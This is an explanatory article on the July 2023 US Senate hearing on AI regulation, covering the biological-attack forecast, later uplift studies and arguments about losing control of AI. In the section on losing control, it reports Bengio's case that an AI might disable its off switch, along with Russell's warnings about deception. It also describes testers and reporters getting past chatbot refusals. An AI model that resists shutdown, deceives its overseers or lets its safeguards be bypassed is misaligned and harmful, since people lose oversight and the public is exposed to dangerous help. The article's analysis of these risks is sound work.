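# The July 2023 Senate hearing "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation"

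## The hearing and what the senators asked

On 25 July 2023 a subcommittee of the United States Senate held a hearing titled "Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation". The hearing lasted two and a quarter hours, and senators questioned three witnesses about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and the laws that might limit them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within two to three years AI could let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned that people could lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. All three asked for binding rules.

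### Procedure and background

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is part of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It deals with legal questions about technology and social media, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Blumenthal's office. It cannot make law by itself, since a bill has to pass both the Senate and the House and then go to the president, but its hearings can collect evidence and build support. Witnesses submit written testimony, swear an oath, read out a shorter version and take questions. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, gave each senator seven minutes per round and left the record open for two weeks so colleagues could send further questions in writing.

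The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the printed record of the hearing, lists five of the eleven members as present. It records no questions from one of the five, Jon Ossoff of Georgia. The questions came from Blumenthal, Josh Hawley of Missouri (the senior Republican), Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) and Marsha Blackburn (a Tennessee Republican).

The same subcommittee had held its first AI hearing on 16 May, with testimony from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus of New York University. Blumenthal opened that session with a clone of his voice reading words that ChatGPT had written. Altman told the senators that government intervention "will be critical" (O'Brien, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*, 2023), and he supported licensing.

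On 21 July, four days before the second hearing, seven companies made eight voluntary safety commitments at the White House. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the official fact sheet, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Among other things, they promised to protect their unreleased models from theft, to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, and to carry out red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously so that its developers can find and fix the weakness.

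The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the full text of the companies' commitments, limits any promise about particular models to those more powerful overall than any released at the time. It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the current frontier, so the promise to red-team new models did not cover any product then on sale. Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", and Russell noted that the companies had promised only to give "significant attention" to dangers such as self-replication. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations. Its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) followed in September.

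Most of the products on that list were large language models, AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce it. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, explained to the senators how they work. A language model estimates how likely any sequence of words is, so it rates "happy birthday" as much more likely than "happy under". A model that counts only pairs of words produces text that barely resembles English. One that looks back three words produces text that is passably grammatical but drifts off the subject. The ChatGPT of the time looked back about 3,000 words, using a circuit with 175 billion adjustable parameters. OpenAI trained it further on sample conversations between paid participants, then on thousands of people's rankings of its possible answers. Russell stressed that nobody could explain how the finished circuit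 produces its answers.

### The witnesses

Amodei had worked at OpenAI, where in 2018 he was among the first researchers to document how smoothly AI systems were improving. He co-founded Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, which means it has a stated public purpose alongside profit. On the morning of the hearing, Axios described him in *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) as the head of a company known for releasing its products slowly. Anthropic had launched Claude 2 in the United States that month.

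In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) asked why anyone should build AI if its risks are so grave. He answered that the benefits could be profound, that American restraint would hand the technology to adversaries, and that the best protections against powerful AI tend to need powerful AI. A company selling an AI model would want these answers to be true, but no senator pressed him on them.

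Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of the Mila institute there, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. His written statement, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), has the clearest explanation of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. He called the problem unsolved and compared it to drafting a contract between two companies. The hiring company cannot list every circumstance that may arise, so the contractor can follow the contract's wording and still defeat its purpose. Setting a goal for an AI system leaves the same gaps, and a more competent system is better at finding them.

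Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had worked on AI for more than 40 years and, for about the last ten, on the problem of how to control it. He directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI and had advised the drafters of the European Union's AI Act.

All three witnesses had signed a public statement in May 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so the panel had no one to argue that the danger was overblown. It also had no one from Meta, the company whose conduct the senators criticised most directly.

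### What the senators wanted

Blumenthal said he wanted to get from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws". He had concluded that the country needed a new regulator that would actively enforce rules and fund research into countermeasures, the AI equivalent of seat belts and air bags. His position reflected a regret, shared by several senators, that Congress had waited too long to act on social media.

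Hawley ranked his concerns as workers, children, consumers and national security. He said company profits did not interest him at all. His nightmare was that two or three corporations would control the AI industry and become governments unto themselves. He doubted that the leaders of either party would let the Senate act. His office's summary of the day, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), highlights Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and jobs sent abroad. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

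The work had been bipartisan so far, but Klobuchar feared that without early action it could become partisan and then produce nothing.

### Elections, fraud and access to data

*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes as surprising how much of the afternoon was spent on extreme risks. The first round of questions, though, dealt with more immediate concerns. Blumenthal began by asking about threats to the presidential election, which was sixteen months away.

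Russell was worried about disinformation tailored to individuals. He said someone could feed a model everything a person had ever published, ask for a campaign aimed at that person, and repeat this for a million people "before lunch". Amodei said Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles, a method it calls constitutional AI, and that these principles prohibit producing misinformation. He added that the model might still not follow them.

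When Klobuchar questioned him, Amodei distinguished between two remedies, watermarks and labels. A watermark is a signal that the developer embeds in a model's output so that software can detect it later. A label is a notice that viewers can see, and whoever displays the material would have to show it. Amodei said companies and researchers could work on watermarks, while Congress could require labels. Klobuchar thought a small notice at the end of a fake video of a candidate would do little good. Russell proposed a big red frame around any machine-made image and cited the rules that force credit card companies to print their main terms in large type. Klobuchar thought the comparison was weak because a hidden late fee is much less serious than a fake report of a nuclear explosion. Bengio mentioned that many countries ban political advertising for a period before a vote.

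Short texts are harder to watermark because they leave little room for a hidden signal. Russell described a proposal from the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, for an encrypted store of everything that models produce. A social media platform could check an uploaded text against the store and learn whether a machine had written it, without seeing anyone's private exchanges. The scheme depends on developers depositing their models' output, and someone running a downloaded model at home has no reason to deposit anything. Bengio had made a similar point about watermarks minutes earlier.

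His own, blunter suggestion was that social media companies should open accounts only for people who have proved their identity, ideally in person. The companies would not do this on their own because it makes signing up harder, but he guessed they would welcome a rule that applied to all of them. No senator asked how this would affect people with good reasons to post anonymously.

Klobuchar also raised telephone scams in which callers use a cloned voice to pose as a grandchild in need of money. Amodei replied that such fraud was already illegal and that he would favour stronger protections, but he left the details to Congress. Bengio said that counterfeiting a human being should carry penalties at least as heavy as those for counterfeiting money.

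Russell argued that without access to social media data, outside researchers cannot test whether the algorithms that choose what hundreds of millions of people see are also shifting their opinions. His group had negotiated for access with one large platform for three years before the company backed out. When he told the director of the digital division at the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, he learned that he was about the tenth person to report the same thing.

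### Ownership and labour

Hawley used his first round to ask about Google's ties to Anthropic. Amodei put Google's stake at "low double digits" and agreed that press reports of $300 million for at least 10 per cent sounded broadly correct. He said Google had no board seats and the relationship was mainly about computing hardware. When Hawley asked whether Google would build Claude into its search engine, Amodei said not at present, and that he could not speak for the future. Hawley replied that a model's ethics depend on who controls it, because a company that depends on advertising will regard holding people's attention as ordinary business. Amodei's assurances about training did not answer that objection, because they concerned how Claude behaves under its present owners and Hawley was asking who might own or steer it later.

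In the second round, Hawley raised a *Wall Street Journal* article about workers in Kenya who had screened descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for ChatGPT. They earned on average between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. Hawley said OpenAI had believed they earned more than $12. Amodei answered that constitutional AI reduces the need for such work, because one copy of the model helps train another. He believed that more than 75 per cent of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada, and that all earned more than California's minimum wage, but he offered to confirm the exact numbers later.

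### Privacy and music

Blackburn asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself. "No," he said. He wanted chatbots to disclose when they collect users' conversations and to formally guarantee that they will forget them. But he considered enforcement as important as new rules. By his rough estimate, callers who ignore the federal Do Not Call list commit hundreds of billions of offences a year, with almost no consequences.

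Blackburn also raised concerns about AI's effect on Nashville's musicians. When the country singer Martina McBride tried to build a playlist on Spotify, she had to refresh the suggestions 13 times before a song by a woman came up. Blackburn feared this kind of filtering, as well as models that learn an artist's sound and imitate it without payment. Russell said he was no expert on copyright. He thought existing law would cover a system that reproduced a melody, but that lawmakers had never imagined other kinds of imitation. When Hawley later suggested paying people for the use of their data, Bengio said this would be difficult because a model blends so many sources that often nobody can trace an output back to one of them.

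### The argument over open-weight models

A policy question near the end of the hearing concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The witnesses called them "open source". Blumenthal and Hawley had already taken a position in a 6 June U.S. Senate letter (2023) to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In February Meta had released a language model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and within days the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The senators complained that Meta had done little to foresee this or to restrain the model. They wrote that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, but LLaMA would comply.

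Bengio, who described himself as a lifelong advocate of open source, told the senators that releasing a dangerous system makes it available to every bad actor, including those with little expertise or computing power. Training such a model might cost $100 million, but adapting a finished one to a new purpose, such as trolling, is cheap. He borrowed a comparison from Hinton, asking whether anyone would allow open-source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. The comparison assumes that a given model is that dangerous, which is the point in dispute. Bengio partly conceded this by saying that only a tiny minority of open-source code was at issue and that governments would have to define, and keep redefining, which systems count. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research like those in medicine.

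Amodei was more specific about which open models concerned him. He thought there was room for small and medium-sized ones, and that the risks of those already released were relatively limited. But he was alarmed by the trend towards ever larger models from companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but nobody can do these things once the parameters are public. He acknowledged that someone might find a way to release a model with safeguards that are hard to remove, and said the advocates of open release should have to solve that problem.

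Russell said that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, a warning on the packet would not clear the seller of liability. He admitted it was unclear where liability for open models should lie, but he thought the people who publish them had to start considering it.

No one at the hearing argued for open models, although the senators' own letter summarizes the case fairly. Access to the full model lets outside researchers find and fix flaws that a closed company might miss, and it keeps a few incumbents from dominating the field. Zuckerberg restated Meta's commitment to open science on the day VentureBeat's article *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* appeared. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst quoted in the R Street Institute's extract from that article, told VentureBeat that the letter was a threat to open source. He argued that officials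 distrust what they cannot easily control and that makers of closed models would be glad to see a competitor disappear. Amodei ran one of those companies, but that does not make his point about withdrawal wrong. His point also answers part of the case for openness, because fixes found by the community do not reach copies that malicious users already have. The argument about concentration is harder to dismiss, and Hawley himself feared an industry run by two or three corporations, even though he had signed a letter against one of the few things that might prevent it.

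Bengio's immediate remedy in 2023 was for governments to stop further releases of large models. He thought this was feasible because so few companies could train them, among them the seven that had just been to the White House. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. Chinese developers are now among the leading makers of open-weight models, so a ban that applied only to American companies would still leave capable models available for download.

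## Amodei's forecast of AI-assisted biological attacks

Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. Amodei told the senators that the scarcity of this expertise helped keep the country safe, and that AI would soon weaken that protection. He said the systems of 2023 could already supply some of the missing knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years (by July 2025 to July 2026), AI systems would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

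### Why he chose the medium term

In his written testimony, Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, which already existed or soon would, included bias, breaches of privacy and copyright, factual errors, and propaganda. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, once AI systems were good enough at science and engineering to help people cause large-scale destruction or to change the balance of power between nations. Long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own and that people might fail to control. He thought unemployment did not fit this scheme, because it would probably take a different form in each period.

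Amodei spent his opening remarks, about five minutes, on medium-term risks because of their "alarming combination of imminence and severity". The short-term risks were in the news every day. He considered the long-term risks potentially real but too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle directly, and suggested that dealing with nearer dangers would be good practice. He also suspected that AI could help people misuse computers, chemistry and nuclear technology, but the risks his company had researched were in biology.

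### Several versions of one forecast

Amodei's written forecast was that AI systems might supply all the missing pieces "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out that condition when he read his shorter statement aloud. Later in the afternoon, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he told Blumenthal that the biological risks were "likely to come in 2 to 3 years", a stronger claim than that there was a substantial risk. Near the end, when Hawley asked each witness for one or two recommendations, Amodei added dates. He said he would target 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". This time he included a loose condition, saying that without something in place to restrain what people could do with AI, "we're going to have a really bad time".

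Amodei was predicting what AI models would be able to do without safeguards, so a world with good safeguards and no attacks would not prove him wrong. Had he left out that condition, two or three years without an attack would count against his forecast. Blumenthal had read the written version, but he still opened the hearing by saying that the most severe biological dangers might be two years away, without mentioning safeguards.

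Amodei still stood by the warning in January 2026, when he published an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in the essay he expected AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) quoted him as writing that biology "is by far the area I'm most worried about". Elsewhere, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had been clear that AI might one day be capable of producing biological weapons. It had been much less clear, he wrote, about the form the risk would take, how to test for it and how it would play out, and the senators had heard little about these uncertainties.

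### The study behind the forecast

Anthropic had been studying the question for six months and outlined its work the day after the hearing, in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). The company had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who first worked out which information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be. They then questioned Anthropic's model through a private interface that lacked the public version's monitoring, and learned to get around its refusals by prompting. The aim was to find out whether a model of that generation could fill in some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon.

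The models sometimes gave the experts detailed, accurate answers at the experts' own level. This happened rarely in most of the areas they tried but frequently in others, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious user work faster and do some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

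The company did not publish the areas, the test questions or the scores. It called the details highly sensitive, and Amodei offered senators a private briefing instead. There are good reasons to withhold them, but the forecast depends on how quickly the models were improving, and outsiders cannot check that without the details.

The outline also lists, among experiments still to do, measuring how much faster people would be with a language model than with a search engine. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with their ordinary resources, such as the internet. Measuring it requires a comparison group that works without the model. Anthropic's 2023 study examined what the model knew and relied on the experts to judge what difference that knowledge would make.

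### The extrapolation

Amodei called his forecast "a straightforward extrapolation". In his written testimony, he said that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He gave a growth rate for each factor but did not calculate the combined rate. The number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years (a factor of 1.4 to 2 a year), and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

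| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, growth per year | 2 | 5 |
| Speed of each chip, growth per year | 1.4 | 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms, growth per year | 2 | 2 |
| Combined growth in one year | 5.7 | 20 |
| Combined growth in two years | 32 | 400 |
| Combined growth in three years | 181 | 8,000 |

Even in the slow case, the inputs to training grow very fast, but that growth alone does not establish how much a given skill improves. A model trained with 400 times the effective resources may go from answering half of biology questions correctly to answering nearly all of them, or it may stay stuck on questions that its training data do not cover. Anthropic's observation that larger models did better shows the direction of the relationship but not its size.

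Even with perfect advice from an AI model, a person would still have to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and turn the product into a weapon, and faster chips would not improve that person's manual skill. The forecast therefore depends on several claims that could be true or false independently: that models come to supply expert knowledge, that novices can use it in a laboratory, that safeguards do not stop them, and, in the version the senators heard, that attacks become a real prospect as a result.

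### Expert knowledge

The public evidence in 2023 was thin. Bengio and Russell both cited a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour questioning GPT-4 and other chatbots. The chatbots named four viruses that might cause a pandemic and outlined how someone might obtain them. No group tried the task with only a search engine, so the exercise could not show whether the chatbots gave any added help, and it involved no laboratory work. Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative and thought none of the four viruses especially likely to start a pandemic. But they expected chatbots to make more dangerous agents widely accessible once scientists had identified them.

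RAND, an American research institute, added a comparison group in a study published in 2024. It randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). At that p-value, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one observed. With 15 teams, RAND could easily have missed a modest effect. The language models tested dated from the summer of 2023, so the result fits Anthropic's own estimate that the effects were small at the time, and it has little bearing on later models.

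By 2025, the leading model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test of practical problems in virology, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also described controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts marked the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer errors that would have ruined the plan.

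*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test with 57 novices and eight sets of problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with model access also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so participants were not using the models' full ability, and more practised users might gain more.

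Anthropic's internal risk thresholds closely resemble Amodei's forecast. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third party's summary, a model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview had probably reached this threshold, and its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached it too. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. Anthropic was judging its own products, and its judgments were partly precautionary. However, independent results on what models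 know support the same conclusion, and Amodei's timing was about right.

The meaning of "ordinary resources" is also shifting to include existing AI models. In 2026, the AI developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model helped a novice with planning more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was small and did not reach statistical significance. A clear finding of no difference would have meant that releasing Beam adds little danger, but both models could still be dangerous.

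### Novices in the laboratory

Sceptics accept much of this but reply that knowing how to do something in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. Tacit knowledge is the skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared viruses to the world's finest clocks and asked The New York Times whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take apart a Swiss watch and reassemble it.

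The largest test of this argument took place as Amodei's two years were up. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They received no instructions and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

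Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

The AI group did better in the detailed results, with a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and a lead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but it makes a very large benefit unlikely for those users and models.

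The trial was also weaker than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks. An earlier pilot, run by Anthropic in 2024, also found no uplift, but it had eight participants, who all did surprisingly well on fairly basic tasks.

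SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, has answered the sceptics at length in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that "tacit knowledge" lumps together very different abilities: handling basic equipment takes days to learn under supervision or weeks alone, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years to learn. It also argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which high-school students routinely acquire. Those students usually have teachers and a working laboratory, so the comparison overstates how easily a lone attacker could learn the same skills. But Hong and colleagues found some support for the paper's argument. More than half of the participants without AI succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge.

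A second reply concerns the trial itself. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth author, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one task, the original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials, but only 12 finished, which suggested that the others lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a suitable method. The 12 who finished were 41 per cent of that group, about twice the success rate implied by the original count.

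Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, though they concede that the people who went wrong early might have failed later anyway. If newer models do give better advice, they have already lowered part of the barrier. A laboratory trial with these models would be better evidence than a reanalysis of the old trial, and Reflection reported in November 2026 that it was in the early stages of running some. Amodei's claim about what novices could do with the knowledge remains unproven, and the best direct test of it, which used models from the start of the period he forecast, produced evidence against it.

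The focus on novices may also be misplaced. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes lone actors, who gain information but still lack the expertise and means to carry out an attack, from organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment. A state programme may gain relatively less from AI but still end up more dangerous because it starts with much greater capabilities. Palacios, despite his doubts about amateurs, worried about experienced people using AI.

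### Safeguards

Amodei's written forecast applied only if nobody put adequate protections in place. Companies have put some in place. In 2023 Anthropic changed how it trained its models and added filters that made dangerous information harder to assemble. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stricter measures because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. These measures include classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous content.

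How well AI models' safeguards work is disputed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed despite the safeguards. The New York Times obtained more than a dozen conversations in which leading chatbots gave scientists plans for making or spreading dangerous agents. ChatGPT refused one request because it was too easy to misuse, then carried it out anyway. When reporters asked Claude about a threat to crops, it declined and suggested an older version of itself, which answered. Anthropic said it had designed Claude to do this because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

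The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. Readers cannot check this because the newspaper withheld the worst parts. The scientists were specialists who knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, which a novice might not. But Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic", and Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine an attack. Anthropic has since strengthened the biological safeguards on its latest models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. Such safeguards do not cover open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

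The condition in the forecast is partly met. There were few barriers in early 2023. There are real ones now, but determined people can still get around some of them.

### Attacks and attempts

No AI-assisted biological catastrophe had occurred by the *Times* investigation in April 2026. The paper counted a few dozen fairly small biological attacks worldwide since 1970 and reported that most experts still considered a major one unlikely. This record is weak evidence about the danger, because such attacks were rare long before chatbots and few people want to commit one.

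Some people have tried to use the technology, however. In August 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor accused of preparing a toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator told the *Times* that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, based on public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. It is not known whether AI helped him, and as a physician he was not a novice.

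Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have contributed to weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The users were scientists who had evaded the company's ban on access from certain countries and disguised the purpose of their work, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it was uncertain of the researchers' aims. In one case, from May, a scientist had asked Claude for help with a grant application to fund experiments on a mosquito-borne virus. Legitimate virologists routinely write such applications, and the people who write them already have the training that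 Amodei feared AI would make unnecessary.

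## Bengio and Russell on losing control of AI

Bengio and Russell thought lawmakers should start addressing the long-term risks of AI at once, although Amodei had told the senators that these risks were too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly. Both feared that people would lose control of AI, meaning they could no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests. This could happen without anyone intending harm.

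### Bengio's argument

Bengio began by distinguishing a system's goals from its competence. Engineers can make a system much better at solving problems without making its goals any better. In his written testimony, he pointed out that a user can redirect the same skill from a useful goal, such as summarising a report, to a harmful one, such as writing disinformation, just by changing the instructions.

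Stating a good goal is also hard because, as he said in his comparison with contracts, nobody can list every circumstance in advance. Work on that problem won the 2016 Nobel prize in economics. A contractor may understand what the client meant and still keep to the wording, so making a system more intelligent would not necessarily correct its behaviour. Bengio doubted that designers could fix the gaps one by one, because people tend to close a loophole only after someone has exploited it. With a powerful enough system, a single exploited loophole could do irreparable harm.

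The last part of the argument is that a system has a reason to disable its off switch if it has a goal that it cannot reach while it is off, even if it has no fear of death. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal if it keeps running, and a 10 per cent chance that someone will turn it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its overall chance of success is 81 per cent. If it can disable the switch without otherwise reducing its chances, the figure rises to 90 per cent. Bengio said this might sound like science fiction but was "sound and real computer science".

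The calculation is logically valid only for a system that plans ahead, knows about the switch and cares only about its task. Whether companies will build such systems is an empirical question. Training might instead produce a system that gives weight to its operators' wishes. Russell's research group has shown that a machine unsure what its user wants can have a reason to accept shutdown, because the user's decision to switch it off is evidence of what the user wants.

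Whether a system that resisted would succeed is also an empirical question. Sceptics often ask how a piece of code could do physical harm. Bengio replied by asking whether it would be impossible for a superhuman system with internet access and a bank account to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, or pay people to act for it. He concluded that nobody could guarantee it was impossible. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is.

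### Russell's argument

Russell reached a similar conclusion from the way his field defines intelligence. Engineers build machines that achieve objectives, and people supply the objectives. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. An AI system with a wrongly specified objective would carry it out just as literally. If it were intelligent enough, it could also prevent human interference, acquire resources and deceive people to achieve that objective.

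Russell's best-known example of the Midas problem was social media. He told the senators that algorithms trained to maximise clicks had learned to manipulate users and polarise societies. In his written testimony he was more careful, and said only that theory and simulations suggest this. The claim was still a hypothesis without the companies' data.

Russell thought language models were worse in one respect, because nobody knows what their objectives are. They learn by imitating human writing, and people write to persuade, to sell, to win office or to find a spouse. A model that imitates this writing well may also pick up those aims. He expected it to acquire many of them as separate "modes", much as it learns separate languages, and to switch between them depending on the conversation.

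Russell cited a long conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney declared its love for Roose, urged him to leave his wife and returned to the theme whenever he changed the subject. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts. The episode fits Russell's account, but also a simpler one in which the model was continuing a familiar kind of romantic text. A mode that ends with the conversation is also very different from the lasting goal in Bengio's argument. Russell worried that researchers could not tell which of these they were dealing with.

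### When the witnesses expected human-level AI

Bengio had once thought human-level AI, which he defined as matching or beating people at most cognitive tasks, was a few decades to a century away. By 2023 he thought it was a few years to a couple of decades away, and he said his fellow Turing Award winners Hinton and LeCun agreed. Hinton believed researchers probably already had everything they needed to build it, while Bengio and LeCun thought parts of reasoning were still to be discovered. Bengio suspected a breakthrough was close. He also expected human-level systems to become superhuman soon afterwards, because computers can share what they learn and copy themselves.

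Russell gave no date for the arrival of general-purpose AI, but he reported that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year felt it was much closer than they had previously thought, and that Hinton's estimate was now 5 to 20 years. To caution against confident predictions, he described how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in a speech in September 1933. The next morning Leo Szilard read about the speech, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

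Blumenthal made the range much narrower, telling the witnesses he thought they all agreed that superhuman AI was not decades away. "We're perhaps just a couple of years away," he said. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei replied that truly autonomous models would take longer than the two to three years he had given for biological risks, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio then corrected the senator, saying there was a lot of uncertainty and it could be a few years or a couple of decades, because research is impossible to predict.

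The couple of years Blumenthal mentioned ended in July 2025 without superhuman AI. Bengio's range extends into the 2040s, so it is too early to say whether he was right, and a range that wide is hard to get wrong. His practical point was that if human-level AI might arrive within five years, at the near end of his range, governments had to start immediately, because new laws and institutions would probably take longer.

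### What language models could not do in 2023

Russell's written testimony listed several reasons why language models were not yet general-purpose AI. They had no memory apart from the text in front of them. Each input passed through a fixed number of circuit layers, so they could not deliberate for long before answering, which made complex planning difficult. Despite millions of examples in their training data, they still could not add long numbers correctly.

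Developers have since found ways around all of these limits. Models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, keep notes in files and run small programs to do arithmetic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the combined effect as a "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's original measurements showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

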